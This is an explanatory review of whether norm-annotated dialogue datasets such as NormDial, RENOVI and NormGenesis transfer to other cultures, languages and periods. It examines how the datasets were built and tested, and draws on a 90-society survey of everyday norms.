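# Do dialogue datasets of social norms hold for other cultures and later years?

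## What norm-annotated dialogue is and what transfer means

Norm-annotated dialogues are conversations whose turns are labeled by whether the speaker follows or breaks a stated social norm. Researchers use them to train dialogue systems such as chatbots and to test how well those systems handle manners. Most datasets cover one to three cultures at one point in time. Transfer is how far such a dataset, or a model trained on it, stays correct for a language, society or period that the data did not cover.

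In an invented example, Mina, a junior employee, has sent a client the wrong file, and her manager, Tom, asks what happened. "Sorry, Tom, my mistake," she says. "The server was down, so I grabbed an old copy. The right one went out ten minutes ago." Tom tells her not to worry about it. An annotator checks each turn against the norm that someone apologising to a senior colleague should admit the fault and say how they have put it right. The annotator labels Mina's reply as adhering to the norm and both of Tom's turns as not relevant to it, though his second would be relevant to a norm about accepting apologies.

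The same conversation could get a different label in another country, language or decade. In an English-speaking office in another country, people may expect a junior to take the blame without offering a reason. Mina's remark about the server would then turn her apology into an excuse, and the label would become "violated". In Korean, she would have to choose a level of politeness for which English has no grammatical forms, and choosing the casual one would break a norm whatever she said about the server. In the same country and language in 1955, calling the manager "Tom" might have been enough to break a norm, even with the server left out of the conversation.

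### What people do and what they approve of

A social norm is an informal, widely shared rule in a group about what behaviour is appropriate in a situation. This definition closely follows the wording of *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, which reports the Global Study of Everyday Norms (GSEN), a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Norms are informal in that, unlike laws, they are not enforced by prosecution. They can cover small details of behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists how close to stand to someone while talking and how loud to be, along with rules that bind only people in certain positions, such as leaders. Role matters a great deal for dialogue because the same form of address can be correct from one speaker and wrong from another. *A theory of appropriateness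 with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a child who may have to call an unrelated adult "Mr" or "Mrs" while the adult uses the child's first name.

The word "norm" also has two meanings. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separated the descriptive norm, what most people do, from the injunctive norm, what most people approve or disapprove of. People often confuse the two because they usually coincide, but they can differ. In one experiment, the psychologists left handbills on the windscreens of 139 visitors to a hospital car park, after either cleaning the floor or covering it with rubbish. Although people widely disapprove of littering, 41% of visitors dropped the handbill when the floor was dirty, compared with 11% when it was clean. When a stranger had just dropped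 a handbill in front of them, drawing their attention to the floor, the figures were 54% and 6%. Organ donation is the reverse case, since many people think it noble but far fewer sign up, as *Behavioral contagion on social media* notes.

Labels in norm-annotated dialogue concern whether people approve of a behaviour, not how common it is. If half the juniors in an office make excuses when they apologise, excuses are common there but may still violate a norm. The GSEN team measured approval and frequency separately by asking some participants how appropriate a behaviour was in a situation and others how common it was.

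The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes what a person thinks people ought to do from what that person believes others think they ought to do, and the second often influences behaviour more. In a study it cites, all the landlords said they would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. An annotator could likewise find Mina's excuse harmless but be sure that the rest of the office would disapprove. Whether the annotator then writes "adhered" or "violated" depends on whether the researchers asked for the annotator's own view or the office's.

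### What the annotation holds and what it is for

The annotation usually records more than whether an utterance follows a norm. For *RENOVI* (2024), a dataset built around Chinese social norms, crowd-workers started from a location, a relationship between the speakers, a topic, and one or more norms, each with a broad category and a specific rule. They then wrote a dialogue of at least eight utterances, at least one of which followed or broke a rule. Each utterance got a norm category and a violation status. If the status was "violated", the annotation also had to include an estimate of the damage, a repaired version of the utterance and a justification for the repair. In Mina's case, the category would be "apology" and the rule about admitting the fault would be a subnorm, a specific rule under that category. *NORMDIAL* (Li, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023) labels turns as adhered, violated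 or not relevant and attaches an explanation, and *NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) adds the speaker's intent and emotional state.

Researchers use these dialogues to train and test models. In training, a model learns from the conversations how to produce suitable replies. In testing, a model receives a conversation and a norm, and has to detect which turns break the norm. A wrong label in training data teaches a model to give unsuitable replies, while a wrong label in a test raises the score of a model that makes the same mistake and lowers the score of one that answers correctly.

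When a chatbot gets a social norm wrong, its user takes the blame. Suppose a newcomer to a country asks a chatbot to draft an apology to a manager, and the draft is breezy where the office expects contrition. The manager thinks the employee is rude and never learns that a chatbot wrote the message. Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, warn that people will misread messages that don't fit their culture, often because of the phrasing and despite what the speaker meant. A tool that flags acceptable directness as rude also does harm, because it pushes people to grovel. Users can't easily catch these mistakes, since they ask for advice precisely because they can't judge the answer themselves. Leibo and colleagues retell a story by the philosopher Peter Railton about someone in that position, a traveller stranded overnight who would happily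 ring an old friend in Dallas but would hesitate to ring another in Tokyo, not knowing how the call would come across.

### Two ways for a dataset to go out of date or out of place

A dataset can fail in a new setting because different situations come up there, or because the right label for the same situation is different. Probability notation keeps these apart. Let x be the input, meaning the conversation together with who is speaking and where, and let y be the correct label. The review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) splits the joint distribution of the data into two factors:

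P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each situation occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the situation. Labels have probabilities because people within a society disagree. If annotators drawn at random from Mina's society would accept her apology four times out of five, then P(adhered|x) is 0.8. In the review's terms, covariate shift means that only P(x) changes between training and use. Label shift, also known as concept shift, means that only P(y|x) changes. The review's example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Full shift means that both change.

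You can't tell from a drop in accuracy which of the two has happened. Suppose a model labels workplace apologies correctly 95% of the time when they are made face to face and 70% of the time when they are made by text message. In the society that supplied the data, 80% of apologies happen face to face, so the model is right 90% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70). In a society with the same rules, but where 80% of apologies go by text, accuracy falls to 75%. Accuracy also falls to about 75% in a society with the original mix of situations, but where the correct label flips between "adhered" and "violated" for 19% of conversations, spread evenly over the model's right and wrong answers (0.81 × 0.90 + 0.19 × 0.10).

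The two problems need different solutions. For the society that apologizes by text, researchers need more examples of those apologies, which annotators from the original society could label. More data from the original society would not help with the society that has different rules, because it would only make the model more confident in its wrong predictions.

### Transfer to a new language, a new region and a later period

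**A new language** changes P(x) when it contains choices that the old language lacks. Korean honorifics are the clearest case. An English dataset cannot contain an example of the wrong honorific, so a model trained only on English has no examples of one of the easiest ways to offend a Korean manager. P(y|x) changes when the same form carries a different social meaning. Hershcovich and colleagues note that a Polish speaker can politely offer help with an imperative, while in English-speaking Anglo-Saxon cultures the imperative would sound rude and people ask a question instead. Strictly speaking, this is a full shift, because the words differ as well. It is a change of label alone only if x is described by its situation, intention and grammatical form ("offers help, using an imperative") and the exact words are ignored.

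**A new region** may share the old one's language, so the same text can appear in both. Hershcovich and colleagues illustrate a change in the inputs, P(x), with beer reviews, a common source of NLP data that means little where nobody drinks beer. A norm dataset full of after-work drinks would have the same problem. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) give a small direct demonstration of a change in the labels, P(y|x), in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*. They showed 24 people from eight countries the same 48 English conversations, some between a boss and an employee, and asked them to pick the most appropriate of five replies that said the same thing in different styles, such as proud, neutral or humble. The range of accepted replies differed by country. Dutch raters leaned towards directness, and Nigerian raters were very insistent that people accept food and gifts. With three raters per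 country, the study illustrates a change in labels but is too small to measure it well. A Japanese rater may also judge a conversation differently in English than in Japanese.

**A later period** brings new situations. For the GSEN, the researchers took twelve behaviours from a study some twenty years older and added three, including using a mobile phone, which was much rarer on a bus at the time of the earlier study. Old labels don't cover such a case. Labels for old situations can also go out of date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of smoking in public without asking permission, which was once unremarkable and is now unacceptable, and gendered language, which few people used to worry about. Leibo and colleagues stress that some norms stay fixed for decades while others change quickly. A dataset's age is therefore a poor guide to which of its labels are out of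 date.

A simple repair is to add the country and the year to the input x. According to the review of generalisation research, including an indicator of the domain in the input turns a label shift into a covariate shift, because the two conflicting labels now belong to different inputs. This works well if the training data contain both domains. For a held-out society, one that researchers exclude from training and use only for testing, the type of shift still changes, but the model has never seen the society's name next to a label. Adding the name therefore teaches the model nothing new, and it has to rely on whatever it learned about that society elsewhere.

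Stating the norm in the input is a stronger version of the same approach, and the detection task of Li and colleagues does this. Given the rule "do not offer a reason when you apologise to a senior", the question of whether Mina broke it has much the same answer in Chicago and in Seoul. The rule itself may not carry over. A model could therefore detect violations of stated norms almost perfectly in a new society without being able to identify the norms people there hold. A model that writes replies to users usually has no stated norm to work from, since users rarely describe their office's norms before asking for a draft.

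### Language, country and culture

Hong and colleagues warn that their English dialogues reflect norms in the United States, not those of Britain, Australia or Canada. A British company that trains a model on them faces a transfer to a new region, even though the language stays the same. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2023) makes the general point that American, British, Australian and Indian English each reflect their own culture, and adds that groups within one region differ as well. Arabic in Algeria and in Saudi Arabia is a similar case, except that the wording also differs. Hershcovich and colleagues report that a model built for the Algerian dialect classified sentiment better than general Arabic and multilingual models, but that is evidence about vocabulary and grammar and doesn't show how far the two countries differ over apologies. Hershcovich and colleagues also mention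 that a fairly homogeneous culture spans several languages in the Nordic countries, so a change of language there might leave most labels intact.

Researchers still use language to stand for culture mainly because it is always available. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a question in Spanish, which might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Unless the user says where they are, the system has only the language to go by. Countries are a better unit for norms, and surveys mostly use them. "Society" here means a country, used as a unit of comparison without assuming that its norms are uniform. Mina's office may have less in common with a farm in her own country than with an office abroad. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) cites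 a survey of 105 benchmarks of cultural alignment, which found them concentrated on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories.

This matters because some existing datasets change language and country together. In the data of Li and colleagues, the Chinese norm is that a junior who receives a compliment from a senior should mention having many shortcomings and promise to learn from those above, while under the American norm a gracious thank-you is enough. The dialogues for the Chinese norm are in Chinese, and those for the American norm are in English. A model that does well on one set and badly on the other may be worse at the language, worse at applying the country's norms, or both. Separating the two requires holding one constant, for example by having people in Ohio and people in Yorkshire label the same English conversation.

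## How the dialogue datasets were built and what their own tests show

Language models wrote most of the conversations and many of the norms in the main norm-annotated datasets. People's role was mostly to write a starting set, correct examples and check samples. A label may therefore reflect how people in a society judge an utterance, or only how a model portrays that society.

The earliest project, *NORMSAGE* (Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues, 2022), wrote no dialogues but used the language model GPT-3 to extract norms from television scripts and from Chinese text messages, phone calls and online videos. *SocialDial* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2023) collected new dialogues that follow or break Chinese norms, and *RENOVI* added longer ones in 2024. *NormDial* (Li and colleagues) covered China and the United States, and *NormGenesis* (Hong and colleagues) added South Korea. Two other resources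 supply norms without new dialogues. *Multi-Cultural Norm Base* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2024) generated norm statements for six cultures, and *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations* (Pujari and Goldwasser, 2024) attached descriptions of norms and violations to conversations from Chinese culture.

| Dataset | Cultures and languages | Size | Source of the norms | Who wrote the dialogues | Who checked |
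|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormSage, by Fung and colleagues | American, Chinese and several others, mostly as shown on US and British television; English and Chinese | About 20,500 norms, 1,250 of them tied to a culture | GPT-3, from conversations | Scriptwriters, and people in real chats, calls and videos | GPT-3; crowd-workers rated samples |
| SocialDial, by Zhan and colleagues | Chinese; Chinese | 6,433 dialogues | The researchers, from politeness theory; ChatGPT for examples of violations | 10 students (1,563) and ChatGPT (4,870) | 16 students checked 300 |
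| *RENOVI* | Chinese; Chinese | 9,258 dialogues | The researchers, extending SocialDial's categories | 15 crowd-workers (512) and ChatGPT (8,746) | Two inspectors and a chief annotator checked 1,012 |
| NormDial, by Li and colleagues | Chinese and American; Chinese and English | 4,231 dialogues | 50 expert-written Chinese norms, which ChatGPT extended | ChatGPT | Native speakers checked the norms; 12 annotators rated samples |
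| Multi-Cultural Norm Base, by Pham and colleagues | American, British, Canadian, Indian, Afghan, Chinese; English | 155,929 norm statements | ChatGPT, from lists of social factors | No dialogues | ChatGPT; native crowd-workers rated 200 norms per culture |
| Cultural Context Schema, by Pujari and Goldwasser | Chinese | About 110,000 descriptions for about 23,000 conversations | Language models | No new dialogues | Automated checks, which the researchers compared with human judgements |
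| NormGenesis, by Hong and colleagues | American, Chinese, South Korean; one language each | 10,800 dialogues | A language model, from survey answers and NormDial's norms | GPT-4.1 | Native speakers or cultural experts checked the norms; six students rated samples |

Several of these datasets derive from work by the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which collects and distributes language data. The LDC drew up ten categories of conversational norm, such as apology and request, with five Chinese norms in each. Li and colleagues built on that list, and Hong and colleagues used its ten categories. Zhan and colleagues took their conversation topics from the LDC, and Pham and colleagues took many of their situations from Zhan and colleagues. The LDC's influence explains why odd topics such as police corruption, counter-terrorism and missing children appear alongside sales and office affairs. In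 one sample prompt, ChatGPT has to write a formal conversation in a restaurant in which a son criticises his mother while they discuss missing children. Because the datasets share a source, agreement between two of them is weak evidence that either is right. Neither the LDC's list nor the lists based on it have a category for refusing or for small talk.

### Norms from television scripts

Fung and colleagues cut their transcripts into five-line pieces. For each piece, they asked GPT-3 to name the norms at work, judge whether each norm was correct, and judge whether it was relevant to the conversation. They then dropped near-duplicates and norms that scored low on correctness or relevance.

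Most of the scripts come from American and British series, including those about other cultures. The norm that a Pakistani bride and groom may not meet until their wedding day comes from *Citizen Khan*, a British sitcom. The norm that Indian hosts should always offer guests food and drink, even if the guests decline, comes from *Outsourced*, an American sitcom about a salesman sent to India. Either norm may be accurate, but the writers probably included it to amuse British or American viewers.

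To test the culture-specific norms, Fung and colleagues picked pairs of norms that another model judged contradictory and hid the names of the cultures. They then asked people familiar with both cultures which norm belonged to which. People got 80% right, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 91% for Western against Muslim norms, 82% for American against Indian, 74% for American against Taiwanese and 73% for African American against white American, with ten pairs in each comparison. This shows that people can recognise which culture a norm is meant to describe, but they could do so just as easily if the norm were a stereotype, and Fung and colleagues acknowledge that some of the norms may look like stereotypes. People also gave these norms an average rating of 4.1 out of 5, which is somewhat better evidence, though it too comes from just a few dozen pairs.

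The project also had GPT-3 check 100 norms that it had written, half of them correct. GPT-3 was about as accurate (81%) as T0pp (82%), an unrelated and much smaller model. But T0pp was better at ranking correct norms above incorrect ones, scoring 92 to GPT-3's 85 on a measure where 100 is perfect. Fung and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 tended to accept the norms because it had written them. Most of the later projects also have a model check text that it or a closely related model produced.

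Fung and colleagues say that a norm applies to the period of the conversation it came from. For a script from *Friends*, one of their sources, that period ended in 2004.

### Dialogues by people and dialogues by ChatGPT

Zhan and colleagues collected human-written and ChatGPT-written dialogues for the same culture at the same time, so their results show the effect of changing only the author. They trained small Chinese language models to spot norm violations and tested them on human-written dialogues. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision (the share of flagged turns that really are violations) and recall (the share of violations that the model flags). One model, a Chinese version of RoBERTa, scored 21 after training on roughly 1,170 human-written dialogues, 9 after training on 4,870 ChatGPT-written dialogues, and 44 after training on both sets.

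The likely reason is that the two sets contain different situations. 88% of ChatGPT's dialogues are formal, compared with 36% of the human-written ones. Only 6% are between strangers, compared with 32%, and 20% take place in restaurants, compared with 6%. Some of this difference comes from the templates the researchers filled in for ChatGPT, while the students had more freedom. The same model scored 87 at telling formal conversations from informal ones after training on human-written dialogues, and 42 after training on ChatGPT's.

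This looks like a covariate shift within China. A model trained on synthetic American dialogues and tested on real Korean ones would face the same problem, in addition to any difference in norms.

*RENOVI* reports a similar pattern: ChatGPT's dialogues helped only when the researchers combined them with human-written ones. It also gives a sense of how much people within one culture disagree. Two inspectors reviewed the labels on all 512 human-written dialogues and 500 of ChatGPT's, and could not agree on 19% of the human-written dialogues and 37% of ChatGPT's. Agreement on whether an utterance was a violation was 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A chief annotator then settled the disputed cases, and the final labels don't show which ones were disputed.

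### American norms by way of Chinese ones

For NormDial, Li and colleagues started from the LDC's 50 Chinese norms and had ChatGPT write more. They then asked ChatGPT for the American counterpart of each Chinese norm, which could be the same norm or a description of how Americans differ. Native speakers with at least ten years' experience of the culture corrected or removed faulty norms, leaving 133 Chinese and 134 American ones.

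An American norm could therefore enter the dataset only as the counterpart of a Chinese norm. The native speakers could remove false norms, but any norm that ChatGPT never produced was left out. The team's own checks may reflect this. Three annotators judged whether the situations that ChatGPT wrote involved the intended norm. For Chinese norms, 98% of the situations that followed the norm and all of those that broke it passed. For American norms, the figures were 90% and 74%. This may be because the American counterparts are vague. It is easier to write a violation of a rule to use a modest set phrase than of a rule to accept a compliment gracefully. For the final version, Li and colleagues removed the situations that did not involve the intended norm.

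They also tested how well ChatGPT detects violations when the prompt includes the norm. Two annotators checked and corrected its labels for 200 dialogues in each language, and the corrected labels served as the answer key.

| Label | Chinese: precision, recall, F1 | English: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adhered | 78%, 84%, 0.81 | 77%, 90%, 0.83 |
| Not relevant | 94%, 81%, 0.87 | 96%, 69%, 0.80 |
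| Violated | 54%, 86%, 0.66 | 51%, 99%, 0.68 |

In both languages, almost half the turns that ChatGPT flagged as violations were not violations. Many only provided context for the violation that followed. Where these labels remain uncorrected, models trained on them are given nearly as many false violations as true ones.

The scores in the two languages are close, but the prompt included the norm each time, so they don't show that ChatGPT had learned Chinese and American manners equally well. The annotators also started from ChatGPT's labels, which probably made them more lenient than if they had labelled the turns from scratch. Raters gave ChatGPT's Chinese dialogues 3.8 out of 5 for naturalness, against 4.5 for ones that people wrote for the comparison. In English, ChatGPT's scored 4.4 and the human-written ones 4.2. A model may therefore do worse on the Chinese half simply because the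 Chinese is stilted.

### Six cultures and a region outside them

Pham and colleagues used descriptions of situations instead of conversations. They described each situation by ten factors, such as topic, location, and the speakers' ages and relative power, and asked ChatGPT which norms apply in each culture. To filter out unrealistic combinations of factors, they trained a classifier on about 41,000 examples. SocialDial supplied 6,433 of these and ChatGPT labelled the rest, so the test of which situations are realistic in Britain and Afghanistan was based partly on dialogues about Chinese culture.

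Native raters scored the norms for correctness on a five-point scale. British norms averaged 3.2, while those of the other five cultures averaged between 3.8 and 4.1. The low British score is surprising for a country with so much English text online, but it may reflect the raters more than the norms. The paper reports five raters per norm in one place and a single annotator per culture in another. If there was only one, a strict British rater could explain the low score.

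One of their tests comes closest, among this group of papers, to testing transfer to a new region. They fine-tuned Llama 3, an open language model, by training it further on their norms. They then tested it on EtiCor, a collection of etiquette statements from five regions, where the model has to classify whether a statement is appropriate for a region. In Latin America, which the training norms don't cover, F1 rose from 67.7 to 76.1, a gain of 8.4 points. The gain was 9.7 points both for India and for North America and Europe, whose cultures the training data do cover. It was 7.9 points in the Middle East and Africa. East Asia had the smallest gain, 7.0 points, but EtiCor's East Asian data leave out China, the only East Asian culture in the training data.

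Most of the gain appeared even for regions that the training data barely covered or left out, and it was perhaps two points larger for regions the data did cover. Fine-tuning probably taught Llama 3 mainly how to do the task, along with some etiquette that holds widely. Its accurate knowledge of Latin America in particular must have come largely from its original training on web text.

Fine-tuning does not always produce such a gain. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 on NormBank, a dataset of situational norms with a large North American share. The model's score rose by 1.5 points on North America and Europe but fell on every other region, including by 3.8 points on Latin America. These tests use single statements, so they don't measure how well a model interprets a conversation or identifies who is senior to whom.

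### How NormGenesis makes a dialogue

Hong and colleagues built the largest set of full dialogues in the table and the only one with three cultures. They began with the LDC's ten categories, as Li and colleagues had used them, and added empathy and respect. Each of the 12 categories has ten subnorms per language, which makes 120 per language and 360 in all.

The researchers first generated the Korean subnorms. They gave a language model South Korean answers to the World Values Survey (WVS), a survey of values repeated in many countries since 1981, and prompted it for rules of conversation that reflect them. The survey can show that Koreans respect authority, but not how to apologise to a department head, so the model had to supply such rules itself. The prompt also told it to avoid "generic or universal norms", which favours rules that seem most typically Korean over those that Koreans share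 with everyone else.

For English and Chinese, the model received the Korean subnorms and the NormDial norms, with instructions to produce a rule that matches the Korean one in meaning and function. The American rules were thus first written as counterparts to Chinese norms and then aligned with Korean ones. This is visible in the printed examples, where the American rule for apologies is that people don't usually bow, even to their elders. The American rule for thanking a superior is that people focus on appreciation and don't mention the superior's rank, whereas the Korean rule is to mention it. Few Americans would list either as a rule of their own. Seven of the 12 American examples concern someone of higher rank. A rule about thanking an interviewer by email, for example, would be included only if a Korean subnorm resembled it.

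Native speakers or cultural experts validated all the subnorms. As with NormDial, they could catch a false rule more easily than notice a missing one.

GPT-4.1 then wrote ten short scenarios for each subnorm and each of three types of dialogue. In the first type the speakers follow the norm, and in the second someone breaks it. In the third, violation-to-resolution, someone breaks the norm, notices and makes amends. In a Korean example, an employee called Minsu presents a wrong figure and blames the accounting team. He sees his boss's expression harden, then apologises for both the mistake and the excuse. The speaker has to recover within the conversation, whereas a repair in RENOVI replaces the offending line. The 360 subnorms produce 10,800 dialogues in total, or 30 each, so any mistake in a subnorm underlies 30 dialogues.

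GPT-4.1 expanded each scenario into a situation of three to five sentences. Hong and colleagues then applied what they call exemplar-based refinement. An expert rewrote one scenario and situation by hand, and the model revised the other nine in the same style until it judged that each text needed no more work, which took 1.2 rounds on average. On a five-point scale, language quality rose from 3.6 to 4.9 in both Korean and Chinese. Agreement with the intended norm rose only from 4.6 to 4.9 in Korean and from 4.9 to 5.0 in Chinese, so refinement mostly improved the prose.

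Refinement could also spread one person's idea of good manners to nine other texts, or introduce GPT-4.1's own tendencies. One of the Chinese subnorms says that bowing is uncommon in everyday apologies. In the first draft of one Chinese example, an employee named Li Ming apologises for being late without bowing, and people find this weird. In the refined version, he bows. Another latecomer, Zhang Qiang, also bows only in the refined version. The quality check would not catch this, because it compares each text only with its own subnorm, which in both cases is a rule against making excuses. It is unclear from the examples whether the bows came from the expert's model text or from GPT-4.1.

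In the last step, GPT-4.1 turned each situation into a dialogue. A language model labelled every turn for adherence, intent and emotion, and experts verified the intent and emotion labels.

### What the NormGenesis tests measured

In the main test, Hong and colleagues compared NormGenesis with older datasets as training material. They fine-tuned four language models on about 1,200 norm-following dialogues per language from NormGenesis, and on similar numbers from NormDial and from SODA, an English collection of socially appropriate dialogues. Each model then added five turns to conversations from two benchmarks, DailyDialog in English and LCCC in Chinese. A judge chose the better of two continuations.

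The judge preferred the models trained on NormGenesis to those trained on NormDial in 51% to 65% of English comparisons and 71% to 79% of Chinese ones. It preferred them to the models trained on SODA in 59% to 65% of comparisons, which were in English only. The team sampled 100 dialogues for its human evaluations. If each figure here also rests on 100 comparisons, it could be off by about ten percentage points either way by chance, and the English results of 51% and 56% would be compatible with no preference.

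It is also unclear who judged the replies. The text describes these results as automatic, which would mean a model judge (a language model that scores another model's answers in place of people), but the table's caption attributes the choices to annotators. The judge answered a single question about which reply was more "appropriate, natural, coherent, and socially norm-aligned". GPT-4.1 is newer than the ChatGPT version behind NormDial and writes better Chinese, so NormGenesis could win on fluency without reflecting Chinese norms any better.

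People did judge a smaller comparison without knowing which model had written what. In Chinese, they chose the model trained on NormGenesis 77% of the time, the one trained on NormDial 18%, and GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning 5%. In Korean, which NormDial doesn't cover, they preferred the NormGenesis model to the untuned one 68% of the time. This is better evidence that the dialogues help, at least in Korean and Chinese, though the raters also considered fluency.

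Hong and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o-mini on NormDial and another on an equal amount of NormGenesis, including violation-to-resolution dialogues. They then gave both models 100 conversations in which someone breaks a norm, taken from ProsocialDialog, a benchmark of ethically difficult conversations. Human judges preferred the NormGenesis model in 82% of cases. The researchers credit the violation-to-resolution dialogues. They may be right, but the two training sets also differ in their norms, the model that generated them and how they were refined. To isolate the effect of those dialogues, the researchers would have needed to train a third model on NormGenesis without them.

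The human raters were six graduate students, four Korean and two Chinese. They agreed well within each group, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 for the Koreans and 0.72 for the Chinese, where again 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their scores also correlated with the model judge's at 0.93 and 0.95. High correlations are easier to reach on this dataset because any rater will give a low score to a dialogue written to break a norm. The paper describes no American raters, although the American dialogues are a third of the dataset and ProsocialDialog is in English.

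### Why none of this tests a held-out society

In each of these comparisons, the training data included the society being tested. The models that continued English conversations had trained on American dialogues, and those that continued Chinese conversations had trained on Chinese ones. The source of the conversations changed from GPT-4.1's scenes to everyday chat, but the rules stayed the same. Hong and colleagues call this generalisation, and it is a useful test of covariate shift. To test a held-out society, they could have trained a model on the American and Korean dialogues and had Chinese raters judge its replies in Chinese.

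The researchers also ran a pilot in Malay and Urdu. GPT-4.1 drafted scenarios and situations in the two languages and refined them as before, and GPT-4o and human raters scored the text before and after refinement. The human scores rose from 2.7 to 4.3 in Malay and from 3.2 to 4.2 in Urdu, which suggests that an expert's example can improve the model's writing in a new language. The pilot is evidence that the method could produce a Malay dataset, though a Malay speaker has to supply the example. The researchers trained no model on the results, and the pilot did not test how a model trained on Korean, Chinese and American dialogues would behave in Malaysia.

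Hong and colleagues advise caution in applying NormGenesis to "new languages, regions, or changing societal contexts" and warn that some outputs may not hold beyond the cultures it represents. They also call their set of norms a "time-bounded snapshot" and recommend that future work track how norms shift. "Snapshot" may be too precise, because a Korean dialogue in the dataset combines survey answers from one period with the output of a model trained on text written over many years. Nobody can say exactly which year's norms it shows.

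### Do Koreans, Chinese and Americans apologise in a different order?

Hong and colleagues also counted how speakers make amends in the violation-to-resolution dialogues.

| Share of dialogues with each strategy | English | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| Explanation | 91% | 88% | 86% |
| Empathy | 91% | 62% | 89% |
| Compensation | 83% | 79% | 72% |
| Humour | 13% | 8% | 12% |

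The elements are much the same in all three languages, except that Chinese speakers express empathy less often. Their order differs more. The most common sequence in English is explanation, apology, compensation. In Chinese the apology comes before the explanation, and Korean speakers express empathy first, then apologise, then explain. Each sequence accounts for only about a third of the dialogues in its language, so most dialogues follow some other sequence.

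The instructions partly set the order of the sequences, so the sequences are weaker evidence that the method captures real cultural variation than Hong and colleagues suggest. Under one of the Chinese apology subnorms, offering excuses to a superior before apologising is inappropriate. A model that follows this rule will put the apology first whatever Chinese employees actually do. The Korean example rule likewise requires an immediate apology with no excuses, yet 86% of Korean dialogues contain an explanation. Some of those explanations may be the original offence, as when Minsu blames the accounting team. If so, the table counts part of the violation as part of the repair.

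Native raters scored these dialogues 4.4 out of 5 in Korean and 4.5 in Chinese for conformity to norms. But their approval doesn't establish the claim about sequences, which is about what people usually do. A Korean rater can find it acceptable to open with empathy without knowing whether most Koreans do.

Research on human apologies could show the order in which Koreans, Chinese and Americans explain themselves. Linguists who compare cultures often give speakers in each country the same situation, such as having lost a book that a professor lent them, and record what they say they would say. Written answers are tidier than real speech, but they at least come from the people in question. Hong and colleagues cite two articles on apologies, both from consumer research. One is on how effective empathy and apology are as recovery strategies, and the other is on whether humorous apologies help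 consumers to forgive. To study the order of explanations instead, someone would have to give the scenario of Mina's wrong file to a few hundred office workers in Seoul, Shanghai and Chicago, ask each of them to write to the manager, and count how many begin by mentioning the server.

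## How much everyday norms differ between societies

Conversations from China, South Korea and the United States would serve almost anywhere if everyday norms barely differed between societies. Checking this requires people in many countries to rate the same behaviour in the same situations, and none of the dialogue datasets contains such ratings. The GSEN is probably the largest survey that does. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports that its participants, from 90 societies, ranked everyday behaviours in much the same order, which gives some support to the view that norm data transfer. The remaining differences give some support to the opposite view. They follow a pattern, so a system that ignores them will repeatedly make the same mistakes in the same societies.

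### How the survey worked

The researchers combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios, such as singing on a bus. The behaviours also include arguing, crying, flirting and listening to music on headphones, and the situations also include a funeral, a library, a job interview and a party. Participants rated how appropriate each scenario was on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate", with no neutral option. The researchers recoded the ratings to run from −2.5 to +2.5.

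To avoid tiring participants, the researchers gave each one a random selection of scenarios. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) reused the survey to test language models in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They report a median of 54 ratings per scenario in each society, with a range from 1 to 217. They estimate that about a fifth of the variance between society averages is sampling noise, or chance in who answered. The measured differences are therefore somewhat larger than the real ones.

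Local collaborators at 125 sites recruited participants through email, social media and survey organisations. They also translated the questions from an English master version, producing 41 questionnaires. The organisers asked them to flag any behaviour or situation that would make no sense locally. To satisfy local ethics reviewers, the survey left out kissing in Saudi Arabia and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait. Both countries are likely to have strict norms about these behaviours, so the omissions probably make norms look slightly more uniform across societies than they are.

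The team registered its hypotheses and analysis plan on 21 June 2023, about three weeks before the first responses arrived. Registering them in advance matters because anyone who searches data on 150 scenarios and 90 societies will find some patterns by chance. By the plan's deadline for data collection, the team had 17,288 participants in 71 societies. The main results come from this smaller sample, and the full sample gives similar results.

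### The same order almost everywhere

People in different societies mostly condemned the same scenarios. In Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms*, Kimmo Eriksson, who co-led the survey, gives the example of using headphones, which people all over the world think is wrong at a funeral and fine on the street. The rating differs far more between these two settings than between countries. The researchers' own account, *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, calls this surprising because most discussion of norms is about cultural difference.

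A shared order would help explain why Pham and colleagues' model improved on Latin American etiquette without training on any examples of it. If most of what counts as rude in Mexico also counts as rude in Canada and India, a model can learn much of it from Canadian and Indian examples.

People also agree on what is wrong with a behaviour. The researchers asked some participants to name the main problem that someone who disapproved of a scenario would have with it. Participants could answer that it is vulgar (coarse or indecent), inconsiderate (bad for other people) or lacking in sense (pointless, or bad for the person doing it). They could also choose "other" or say that nobody would disapprove. The researchers then split the societies in half by how individualistic their morality is, and compared how often people in each half chose each concern.

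| Concern | Example | Correlation between the two halves | Share of variance that the behaviour alone does not explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulgar | Kissing in a job interview | 0.96 | 9% |
| Inconsiderate | Laughing out loud in a library | 0.92 | 60% |
| Lacking sense | Reading a newspaper at the cinema | 0.88 | 79% |

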